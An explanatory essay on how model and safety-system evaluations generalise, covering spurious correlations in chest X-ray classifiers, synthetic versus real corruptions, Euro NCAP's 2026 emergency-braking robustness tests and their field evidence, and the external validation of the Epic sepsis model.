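Even when models with higher accuracy on the old images generally have higher accuracy on the new ones, the reverse may be true on a group of the new images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, using four collections of images, and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy on the first four collections and accuracy on the whole fifth collection had a correlation of 0.86. The team then used a program to search the fifth collection for images on which the correlation was as low as possible. It found 55,000 images, about 77% of the collection, with a correlation of −0.60.

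Most of the images can go against the overall trend. Suppose there are 100 new images. The model with the lower old score gets 60 of the first 77 right and 8 of the other 23, and the model with the higher old score gets 58 and 20. The second model gets more right overall, 78 to 68, even though it does worse on the 77.

Because the program searched for a negative correlation, some of what it found could have been chance. To check for this, Salaudeen and colleagues tested the chosen images on models not used in the search. Random selections of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the negative correlation either. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. A hospital that treats many such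 patients could therefore get less accurate results by choosing the model with the highest overall accuracy.

These groups vary widely in size. In PACS, a benchmark of drawings and photographs, the largest clearly reversed group was only 6% of the images. The conference abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues sensibly claims only that the overall line "can be an artifact" of averaging.

### Real and imitation weather

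In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic corruptions can stand in for real ones when evaluating segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The team tested each model on Cityscapes images with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at the middle severity, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

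| Imitation | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that imitations are a reliable stand-in for real conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) draws the same conclusion, but from the same two datasets, so it adds little independent support. The separate rows justify less confidence. A carmaker that chose a model by its score in imitation fog would learn little about its rank in real fog, and imitation frost would be a better guide.

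The correlation of 0.759 and the 0.24 in the 2020 study measure different things. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy before comparing, and Agnihotri and colleagues did not. A model that is better at street scenes in general will tend to do well in both imitation and real weather. The higher figure is the relevant one for choosing between finished models, but it is poor evidence that a technique which helps against imitation snow will also help against real snow. Neither correlation shows whether error rates under imitation and real conditions match.

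### A slightly stronger shift

A result at one strength of corruption may not hold at the next, even when the kind of corruption is the same. Li, Hong and colleagues added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits in ten steps of increasing strength. They trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy digits, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve robustness. They then picked the networks from each method that did best at the fourth step and tested them on stronger noise.

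| Network and training method | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

At step 4 a buyer would see almost no difference between the two ResNet-50 rows, but two steps later they are more than 20 points apart. For the small network, the order of CAD and Mixup reverses after one step. Each figure averages only three networks, and the spread is wide in places, but the falls are too large to be chance. The mCE can also hide such differences because it averages five severity levels into one number, so two networks with the same average may fail at different severity levels.

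Li, Hong and colleagues also adapted CLIP to new tasks and found it very sensitive to kinds of change that were rare in its training data. Even mild versions of these changes could reduce its accuracy disproportionately more than that of networks trained from scratch. Diverse training data evidently protects a model against only some changes.

### ControlledShifts and its two scores

As with models A and B, the better model may also be the one that loses more. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., August 2026) therefore scores each model separately on how well it performs and how much performance it loses. This benchmark tests programs that predict where nearby road users will move, which a self-driving car needs to plan its path.

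The team collected no new data. They took about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and held out unusual ones for testing in three ways:

- the 15% of scenes with the most road users who don't affect the car, with those road users deleted
- the 15% of scenes with the highest danger score for the car
- scenes with distinctive road layouts, mostly long straight roads

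The software calculates the quality and stability scores in the same way but with different reference errors. For each error measure, it divides the reference error by the model's error, once on familiar scenes and once on held-out ones, and takes the geometric mean of the two ratios. It then averages the results over five error measures and the three tests. For the quality score, the reference error comes from a naive predictor that knows only the car's own past path. For the stability score, it comes from the same model design trained and tested on a random split of the scenes.

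One of the five measures is the distance between a road user's true final position and the closest of six predictions. In the first test, the Wayformer model's error was 2.43 metres on familiar scenes and 2.94 metres on held-out ones. The naive predictor's errors were 11.36 and 12.76 metres, which are 4.68 and 4.33 times as large, so Wayformer's quality on this measure is about 4.5. With a random split, Wayformer's errors were 2.31 and 2.33 metres, which are 0.95 and 0.79 times its errors in the first test, so its stability is about 0.87.

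These are the averages over the three tests:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.8. The naive predictor is by far the least accurate but the most stable, because it had little accuracy to lose. It also made smaller errors on the third test than on the random split, presumably because movements on straight roads are easier to predict, so stability partly reflects how hard the scenes are. With five models and one training run for each test, small gaps, such as the one between MTR and SceneTransformer, may be due to chance.

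The quality score is also limited, because four of its five measures concern distance from the true path and only one counts predictions that come within 25 centimetres of another road user. On the dangerous scenes, AutoBot's rate of such near-collisions rose by 45%, the largest rise of any model, but only to 3.2%, compared with 6.6% for Wayformer. A developer who cares most about collisions might reasonably prefer AutoBot, even though it is the least stable model in the table.

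All of this concerns predictions about recorded traffic. Navarro and colleagues did not test whether cars with a higher-scoring predictor drive more safely. Euro NCAP's braking tests come closer to measuring safety on the road because they test a whole car on a track.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Once a system is in use, the images it receives are unlabelled, and labelling them costs money. Several methods try to estimate accuracy without labels. Bayram and Ahmed (2023) review some of them in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*.

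Average thresholded confidence estimates a model's accuracy on new images from the model's confidence in each answer. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 old images right. The tester finds the confidence level that exactly 900 of the model's answers exceed, say 0.62. If only 780 of 1,000 answers on new images exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 78%. A related method, difference of confidences, estimates the loss of accuracy from the fall in average confidence. Both methods give wrong estimates if the model is just as confident when it is mistaken.

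Mandoline, another method, lets users group images by features they expect to affect accuracy. If a model gets 95% of day images and 70% of night images right, and night images rise from 10% to 40% of the total, estimated accuracy falls from 92.5% to 85%. The estimate will be too high if the new night images are darker than the old ones.

A fourth method compares models with each other. Christina Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that where models' accuracy on old and new images falls on a line, the rate at which two networks give the same answer does too. *Accuracy on the Curve* reports that the two patterns match almost perfectly when the data has no misleading cues. A tester can therefore count, without labels, how often pairs of models agree on old and new images, fit a line to the results, and use it to estimate each model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the old ones.

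However, *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) also found that agreement between models is higher than their accuracy when the data contains a spurious correlation, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. If every model has learned that animals on snow are wolves, they will all agree that a husky on snow is a wolf. The method then overestimates accuracy when a warning would be most useful.

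No method that uses only the inputs can detect a change in which answer is correct. Bayram and Ahmed define covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the relation between input and answer stays the same. For a shop's classifier of "this season's products", that relation changes every spring. The same photograph of a coat then needs a different label, but the model's confidence in its answer stays the same.

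A good check on any of these estimates is to have people label a small random sample of images from current use. If the model got 160 of 200 right, its accuracy is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 86%, which is enough to reject an estimate of 90%.

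## Euro NCAP's tests of automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) usually uses a camera or radar to detect a likely collision, and brakes if the driver doesn't. Millions of cars have it, so researchers can estimate how many crashes it prevents. Euro NCAP, an independent European organisation that gives new cars up to five stars for safety, has included AEB in its ratings since 2014. Its laboratories drive a complete car towards a dummy vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist on a test track, so the result depends on the sensors, software and brakes together.

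Until recently, each test used a few fixed speeds and positions. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues, 2026) explains that this was no longer enough, because carmakers could optimise their systems for the published test points, and some cars that scored well there did much worse after small, realistic changes. Euro NCAP worked on a remedy with laboratories and carmakers for three years. Since January 2026 it has awarded points for robustness, meaning consistent performance across a range of conditions around each test.

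### From four cases to a grid

One test imitates a common rear-end crash, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes. The old version had one combination of speeds, one impact location, two following distances and two strengths of braking, which made four cases. The impact location is the point on the tested car's front that would hit the target if the tested car didn't brake, measured across the car's width from 0% to 100%. The 2026 version has eleven speed combinations and seven impact locations, which makes 77 cases if every combination counts, before testers vary the following distance or the braking.

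A small shift in impact location can make a test much harder. Suppose a child walks out from behind a parked van at 5 km/h, into the path of a car 1.8 metres wide. If the car doesn't brake and its centre hits the child, the child has walked 0.9 metres across the car's path. At an impact location of 25%, the child has walked only 0.45 metres. The car then has about a third of a second less to detect the child and brake, and at 50 km/h it travels 4.5 metres in that time.

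Each case is a cell in a grid, and the cell's colour depends on how fast the car is still moving when it hits the target. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) gives these bands for a car that approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h:

| Colour | Speed at impact | Points for a standard-range cell |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No impact | 1.00 |
| Yellow | Up to 10 km/h | 0.75 |
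| Orange | Over 10 and up to 20 km/h | 0.50 |
| Brown | Over 20 and up to 30 km/h | 0.25 |
| Red | Over 30 km/h | 0 |

The standard range covers the basic conditions and makes up about 80% of the score. The extended range, which has higher speeds and impacts nearer the edge of the car, makes up about 10%. A cell in the extended range earns full points for any colour except red, but the car gets nothing for this range unless it earns at least half of the points. Robustness layers make up the last 10% or so. Each layer changes one more condition in a standard-range test, such as the pedestrian's speed or the lighting.

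A car can still score well without being robust. In a test worth ten points, a car that avoids every standard-range collision but fails everything else gets eight. Palao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect later versions of the scheme to give robustness more weight.

Robustness points count only if the car earns at least half of the standard-range points in the same test. Without this minimum, a car that braked weakly in all conditions could earn points for consistency, much as the naive predictor got the best stability score in ControlledShifts. Tests at very low speeds, such as pulling away from a junction, have wider ranges in 2026 but will not have layers until 2029.

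### Carmakers' predictions and random checks

Testing every cell would take too long, so the carmaker predicts the colours. It can simply state its predictions, which the protocol calls a self-claim, or base them on computer simulations that follow Euro NCAP's rules. For most scenarios, Euro NCAP then randomly picks three to five standard-range cells and two extended-range cells, excluding any the carmaker predicted would be red. A laboratory tests the car in the selected cells.

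A car with self-claimed predictions that passes two of three standard-range checks keeps 67% of its predicted score for that range. If it passes only one, it keeps nothing. Suppose a maker predicts green everywhere, but a fifth of the cells are really yellow. An accurate prediction would earn 95% of the points. The exaggerated one has a 51% chance of passing all three checks and a 38% chance of passing two, so it earns about 77% on average. Exaggerating therefore lowers the expected score, as long as the checks reveal the true colours. The laboratories allow a tolerance of 2 km/h, so a very slight exaggeration might still pass.

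Five of the layers concern how the car and the target move. For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly picks one of these five layers from those the carmaker has claimed and adds it to the standard-range checks. In the test where the car ahead brakes, for example, that car may brake 2 m/s² harder or more gently, or the gap between the cars may change by half a second. Another layer replaces the steering and accelerator robots with a human driver a few seconds before the impact. The protocol suggests that this driver look at a phone or the car's screen to avoid reacting to the target by accident.

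If the car performs worse than the layer's requirement, the layer fails for that scenario and the laboratory repeats the test without the layer. Some of the harder changes have lenient requirements. For example, when the lead car brakes harder than usual, any colour except red passes.

A carmaker loses fewer points for a false claim about a layer than for a false claim about a cell. Euro NCAP divides the robustness points for a scenario equally among the layers that apply, and nine apply to the braking-lead-car test. If the whole test is worth ten points, each layer is worth about 0.11. Only three of the nine layers concern movement, and Euro NCAP checks one of those three, so it would catch a single false claim among them about a third of the time. The carmaker would then apparently lose only the credit it should not have had. If the same layer fails in two scenarios with the same kind of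 target, such as pedestrians, the penalty is larger because Euro NCAP counts the layer as failed in every scenario with that kind of target.

### Weather, glare and clothing

The other six layers in the braking-lead-car test concern perception. They cover a different type of vehicle ahead, an unusual appearance, bad weather, darkness, low sun and clutter near the road. The evidence for these layers is mainly the maker's own data from real driving, so two thirds of the test's robustness points rest on evidence that Euro NCAP doesn't routinely check on a track. In the test where an adult pedestrian crosses from the near side, six of the ten layers rest on such evidence, including one for changes in appearance such as dark or reflective clothing.

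For the rain, fog and low sun layers, the maker has to show only that the function remains available, meaning the system can still detect and classify objects. A car could meet this requirement and still brake too late in fog. For the darkness and headlamp glare layers, the protocol also covers how well the car performs.

Data from real fog avoids the main weakness of ImageNet-C, which uses software to add fog to images. But a carmaker that gathers its own evidence has an interest in the result, and Palao and colleagues admit that this part of the programme is "not fully independent". They describe the arrangement as temporary.

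Euro NCAP can require track tests for some perception layers, and its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes how to run them. In these tests, a laboratory may put a rubbish bin, two parked bicycles, four bollards or a lamp post near the path of a crossing pedestrian, or add a second pedestrian there who stands still. At night it may leave an oncoming car in the next lane with its headlights on. None of the layers involves a deliberate attack, such as a sticker that hides a road sign from the car.

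### Development tests on four cars

Before choosing the layers, Euro NCAP tested a longer list of changes on four unnamed cars. The cars first took two basic tests, one with an adult crossing from the far side and one with a stationary car ahead. Testers then repeated them with changes such as these:

- a speed bump, traffic cones or a parked car
- a pedestrian in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress
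- two pedestrians, or one jogging on the spot
- a gentle weave of 0.2 or 0.4 metres in the tested car's own path
- a stationary car turned by 45, 135 or 180 degrees

According to Palao and colleagues, some systems with high scores in the basic tests braked far less effectively after minor changes, such as adding a parked car on the near side, traffic cones along the road or an object that partly hid the pedestrian. Turning the target slightly also had a disproportionate effect on some cars. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position reduced performance more often than changes to its appearance or surroundings.

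Wider ranges of speed and impact location caused fewer problems. Most systems performed consistently until they had very little time to react, for instance when a hidden pedestrian stepped out and the impact location was 25%.

The published results for the four cars show only whether a change affected none, fewer than half, more than half or all of the runs. They don't include how fast the cars hit the target. Four cars are also too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are. Still, one car that fails because of a few traffic cones is enough to show that a high score at a fixed test point doesn't guarantee good braking in slightly different conditions.

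### Crashes that emergency braking prevents

AEB prevents rear-end crashes. In 2015, Euro NCAP announced in *Study Confirms High Effectiveness of Low Speed Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* that cars with an early, low-speed version had 38% fewer of these crashes. The data came from five European countries and Australia, according to ETSC's *New study confirms real-world safety benefits of autonomous emergency braking*. The research article, *Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes*, compared cars with AEB to similar cars without it and found no statistical difference in benefit between zones with speed limits up to 60 km/h and faster zones.

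The largest study, MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes in the United States. It comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share equipment records that researchers match with police crash reports. AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in model years 2021–2023. The study counted a car as equipped if it left the factory with AEB, even if the driver later turned it off, so AEB that is left on may prevent somewhat more crashes.

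German insurers found a similar effect by comparing the kinds of crash in an insurance database (Kuehn and Bende, 2026, *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*). Collisions with a moving or waiting vehicle ahead made up 25% of crashes among cars without AEB and 12.5% among cars with it. The fall in share understates the reduction in these collisions, because preventing them also lowers the total number of crashes. If AEB prevents no other kinds of crash, 25 such collisions in every 100 crashes must fall to about 11 for their share to reach 12.5%, a reduction of 57%. This is close to the PARTS figure, but the German group with AEB contained only 160 crashes.

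The benefit for pedestrians and cyclists is smaller and less certain. PARTS found 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, found a larger effect in 2022. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* reports that cars with pedestrian AEB had a 30% lower rate of pedestrian crashes with injuries. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the studies cover different cars and crashes.

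### Induced exposure in the Swedish study

Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, studied injury crashes in Sweden from 2012 to 2022, using police and emergency hospital records. They knew how many pedestrians each group of cars had hit but not how far the cars had driven, so a low number of crashes might mean only that few cars had AEB.

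Amin and colleagues used induced exposure, a method that replaces the missing data on distance driven with a count of crashes that AEB shouldn't affect. They chose crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. If both groups meet similar traffic, the number of cars struck from behind shows roughly how much driving each group did.

| | Cars with pedestrian AEB | Cars without it |
|---|---|---|
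| Pedestrians hit | 438 | 1,690 |
| Cars struck from behind | 1,361 | 4,206 |
| Pedestrians hit per 1,000 cars struck from behind | 322 | 402 |

The estimated reduction is

1 − (438/1,361) / (1,690/4,206) = 19.9%

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 30%. Among cars with cyclist AEB, 379 hit cyclists and 786 were struck from behind, compared with 2,959 and 4,898 among cars without it. The same calculation gives a reduction of 20.2%.

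The result depends on the assumption that AEB doesn't change how often other drivers hit the car from behind. This may not be quite true, because sudden braking could surprise the driver behind. If AEB had increased these crashes by 5%, about 1,296 of the 1,361 would have happened without it, and the true reduction in pedestrian crashes would be about 16%.

The estimate would also be wrong if cars with AEB spent more time on fast roads, where there are few pedestrians. This probably doesn't explain the result, because Amin and colleagues found a reduction of 19.9% on roads with limits up to 50 km/h and 19.8% on faster ones. The second figure is very uncertain, though, because those roads had only 183 pedestrian crashes. Cars with AEB also tend to be newer and may have better headlights or more careful owners, and the method can't fully separate these effects from that of the braking.

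The reduction in pedestrian crashes was 34% at intersections but only 11% on straight roads, and the 11% figure could be due to chance. In darkness the reduction was 17%, with a margin of error of 18 points. For cyclists, the reduction was larger on straight roads than at intersections.

### Predicted and observed benefits

Amin and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 forecast by Haus and colleagues, who estimated that AEB with pedestrian detection would reduce the risk of death by 84% to 87%. The forecast is not directly comparable with the Swedish figure of 20%, because it concerns deaths rather than crashes. AEB that only slows a car can save the pedestrian's life without preventing the crash.

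Suppose cars without AEB would hit 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom would die. AEB prevents 200 of the collisions, including 20 fatal ones. In the other 800, it slows the cars enough to save 65 of the 80 people who would have died. Deaths fall by 85%, from 100 to 15, although collisions fall by only 20%.

If this had happened in Sweden, the remaining crashes would have been much less severe. Amin and colleagues checked the hospital records and found no such change. Of the 138 pedestrians injured by cars with AEB, 17 (12.3%) had at least one serious injury, compared with 67 of the 562 (11.9%) injured by cars without it. They suggest that AEB either prevented a crash or didn't brake at all.

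The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The 95% interval for the 12.3% figure runs from about 7% to 18%, so AEB could have made the remaining crashes moderately less severe. It might also have turned some serious crashes into minor ones while preventing other minor ones, which would leave the proportions much the same.

But the data do conflict with Haus and colleagues' forecast that serious injuries would fall by 83% to 87%. About 12 of every 100 pedestrians hit by cars without AEB had serious injuries. A fall of that size would leave about two serious injuries among the 80 pedestrians whom cars with AEB still hit, or roughly 2%, which is well below the lower end of the Swedish interval. The comparison isn't exact, because the forecast was for the United States and may have assumed better systems than those in Swedish cars. But it suggests that the different outcome measures can't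 explain the whole gap.

Amin and colleagues offer other explanations. Real crashes may differ from those engineers used to develop AEB, drivers may steer or accelerate in ways the systems weren't designed to handle, and carmakers may set the systems to brake less readily, to avoid needless braking.

Track tests by Transport Canada support the idea that forecasts assumed too much of AEB. *Automatic Emergency Braking* (Anctil, Charlebois and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that AEB could help in 80% of rear-end, pedestrian and cyclist crashes if it could stop the car in all circumstances. But when a child dummy came out from behind an obstruction, 96% of the cars tested did not meet a standard taken from a United Nations regulation. Without the obstruction, 43% did not meet it, though only seven cars took that test. The cars dated from 2013 to 2022, and many were not designed to meet the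 standard.

### Test scores and crash rates

All these field studies compare cars with AEB to cars without it, so they show that AEB works, but not that cars with higher AEB scores have fewer crashes than cars with lower scores. The comparison between scores matters more to today's buyers, because EU law has required AEB in all newly registered cars since July 2024.

Researchers have compared scores with real outcomes for another part of Euro NCAP's rating, which measures how well a car protects people in a crash. Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, in *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, cite studies from the early 2000s in which the crash tests seemed to predict real outcomes. *Correlation Between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity* (2014) compared scores for the design of car fronts with the injuries of about 1,200 Swedish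 pedestrians. Amin and colleagues report that evaluations of this kind found less severe outcomes with higher-scoring cars, particularly at low speeds. This is good evidence that Euro NCAP can design a test with predictive validity, but it doesn't show that the braking tests have it, because the design of a car's front has little to do with how well its software recognises a pedestrian.

A similar published comparison for AEB scores is hard to find, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In IIHS's field study, cars with pedestrian AEB had no lower crash risk than other cars at night on roads without streetlights. Many systems also did badly in the dark in track tests. In IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 12 vehicles got a basic rating or no credit at night, and eight of them had received one of the two top ratings in daylight. The tests and crash records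 both show that darkness is a weakness of these systems, but they don't show whether the cars that did best in the night test have fewer crashes at night.

Kuehn and Bende found that AEB seemed to help most in the situations Euro NCAP had tested for longest. Collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing at right angles, which Euro NCAP has tested since 2016 for pedestrians and 2018 for cyclists, made up 114 of 346 cases without AEB but only one of 12 with it. Collisions while the car was turning, which Euro NCAP began testing in 2020 and 2023, made up 97 of the 346 and seven of the 12. This fits the idea that carmakers improve what Euro NCAP tests. But with only 12 AEB cases, a few crashes could change these proportions, and Euro NCAP may have started with the situations that were easiest for the technology.

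IIHS concluded that its own test, which covered speeds only up to 25 mph, represented a small fraction of the rear-end crashes AEB is meant to address, but AEB was also preventing crashes at higher speeds. Amin and colleagues are more critical and write that neither regulatory nor consumer tests seem valid for real situations. But they base this on AEB's low overall benefit, and AEB could prevent fewer crashes than expected even if the scores ranked the cars correctly.

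A direct study could again use induced exposure to compare high-scoring and low-scoring cars that all have AEB, but it would need data on many crashes. If AEB prevented 25% of pedestrian crashes in high-scoring cars and 15% in low-scoring cars, the high-scoring cars would hit 12% fewer pedestrians. If the 438 Swedish cases were split equally between the two groups, a difference of nearly 20% could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about six times as many cases to be likely to detect the 12% difference. The PARTS data might be large enough if the partnership linked American test results to individual models.

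Such a study isn't possible yet for the 2026 robustness layers, because the first cars rated under the new rules are less than a year old. The Swedish and German studies used crashes only up to 2022. Until enough of the new cars have been in crashes, nobody can tell whether cars hit fewer people if they keep their scores when testers add a lamp post or change the pedestrian's speed.

### How ratings change cars

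Ratings give carmakers a strong reason to improve their systems, even without proof that scores predict crash rates. After IIHS introduced a harder test at higher speeds, only three of the first ten small SUVs got a good or acceptable rating in April 2024. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles did, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). That is a large change for ten months, though the comparison may overstate the progress because the two groups contained different models.

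Ratings can affect sales and running costs. IIHS made a high score for pedestrian AEB a condition of one of its safety awards, which carmakers use in advertising. Sari describes how British insurers added Euro NCAP's low-speed AEB test to the system that sorts cars into insurance groups, so better AEB could mean lower premiums. Laws and voluntary agreements have also helped to spread AEB, and ratings are probably not the only reason it has improved.

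The same incentives can lead a carmaker to improve only what the tests measure. Kuehn and Bende found that crashes in which another vehicle cuts in front made up a larger share of rear-end collisions for cars with AEB than for cars without it. They want Euro NCAP to add more realistic conditions, including rain, fog, glare, dense traffic and motorway barriers, and to give more weight to turning.

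Harder tests could also encourage carmakers to build cars that brake too readily, which would annoy drivers and might cause rear-end crashes. If AEB cuts a car's speed by more than 35 km/h in a test that starts at 40 km/h or more, Euro NCAP requires the carmaker to submit evidence that false alarms are rare in normal driving. Euro NCAP may then check this on the track in situations where the car should not brake.

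## The Epic sepsis model and validation in hospitals

Hospitals usually know within days whether a patient developed the illness that a warning system predicted, whereas it will take years of crash records to show whether Euro NCAP's 2026 scores predict safety. The Epic sepsis model is one of the best-studied of these warning systems, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it before most of the independent tests appeared.

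Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that adds up weighted items from the patient's record, including antibiotics, and produces a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, but each hospital chose its own.

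### Why a new hospital is a test of robustness

Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations, so using it at any other hospital exposes it to distribution shift. The patients may be sicker, and staff may record vital signs less often or send blood to the laboratory later, which leaves the model with less data. Treatment habits may also differ. For example, an antibiotic order is weaker evidence of sepsis at a hospital where doctors order antibiotics at the first suspicion of infection than at one where they wait for test results.

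Researchers compared the model's performance across nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

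Studies like this usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. If two patients with sepsis score 9 and 5, and three without it score 7, 4 and 2, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

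Most clinical models lose some accuracy at a new site. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 tested their models on outside data, where the AUC was 0.037 lower on average and fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases. Two US datasets accounted for 83% of the validated studies, so the average may not hold for hospitals elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) found that the AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1.

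A model can rank patients well at a new hospital but miss many more true cases. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) covers models that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy. At outside sites, their pooled AUC was 0.91, but their sensitivity, the share of true cases they caught, was 68%, compared with 81% in the main analysis. One plausible reason is that AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all scores are lower at the new hospital, their order can stay the same while fewer patients reach the alert threshold.

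### The 2021 study at Michigan Medicine

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the Epic model on more than 38,000 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

With an alert threshold of 6, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who triggered no alert, was 83%, according to Patient Safety Solutions. In 1,000 such hospitalisations, the model would flag about 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis and 158 of the 930 without it. Staff would therefore receive alerts about 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight flagged patients would have sepsis.

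Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply. Epic argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. But the choice of threshold can't explain the AUC of 0.63, because AUC takes every threshold into account. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more sepsis cases, and the model already missed two thirds of them at the researchers' threshold of 6.

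Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is about 7% of the sepsis cases in the study. The model flagged roughly 6,800 patients, so staff would have had to check about 37 for each of the 183. A hospital might accept that for such a deadly illness, though staff who see so many false alarms may start to ignore them.

### What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

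Epic and the Michigan team also disagreed about what the model should predict. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered its definition imprecise, because hospitals bill differently and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.

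Changing the definition of sepsis can affect the AUC more than changing hospitals typically does. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied a later version of the model on 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They compared the same scores with three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition based on US quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.85 under the CDC's. The gap of 0.09 between the highest and lowest is more than twice the average loss in the intensive-care review.

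The timing of the scores matters even more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the original model again at Michigan Medicine, using 77,582 hospitalisations. The study calculated the model's performance three times, each time excluding more of the late scores. The signs of treatment in the last row are orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test.

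| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital scored above Epic's published range or below chance, depending on which predictions were counted. The drop from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 in the 2021 study is poor evidence of what changing hospitals does by itself, because the definition and the timing also changed.

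The last row matters most to a doctor who hopes to learn something new. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalisations, so choosing patients at random would have been about as accurate as the alerts. In 85% of sepsis cases, there was some sign of treatment before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues conclude that much of the model's apparent performance came from doctors' own suspicions, which reached the model through their orders. This is called label leakage.

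Part of the drop occurs because the record contains less data early in a hospital stay. To check this, the team built a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.06 of that was due to its reliance on orders.

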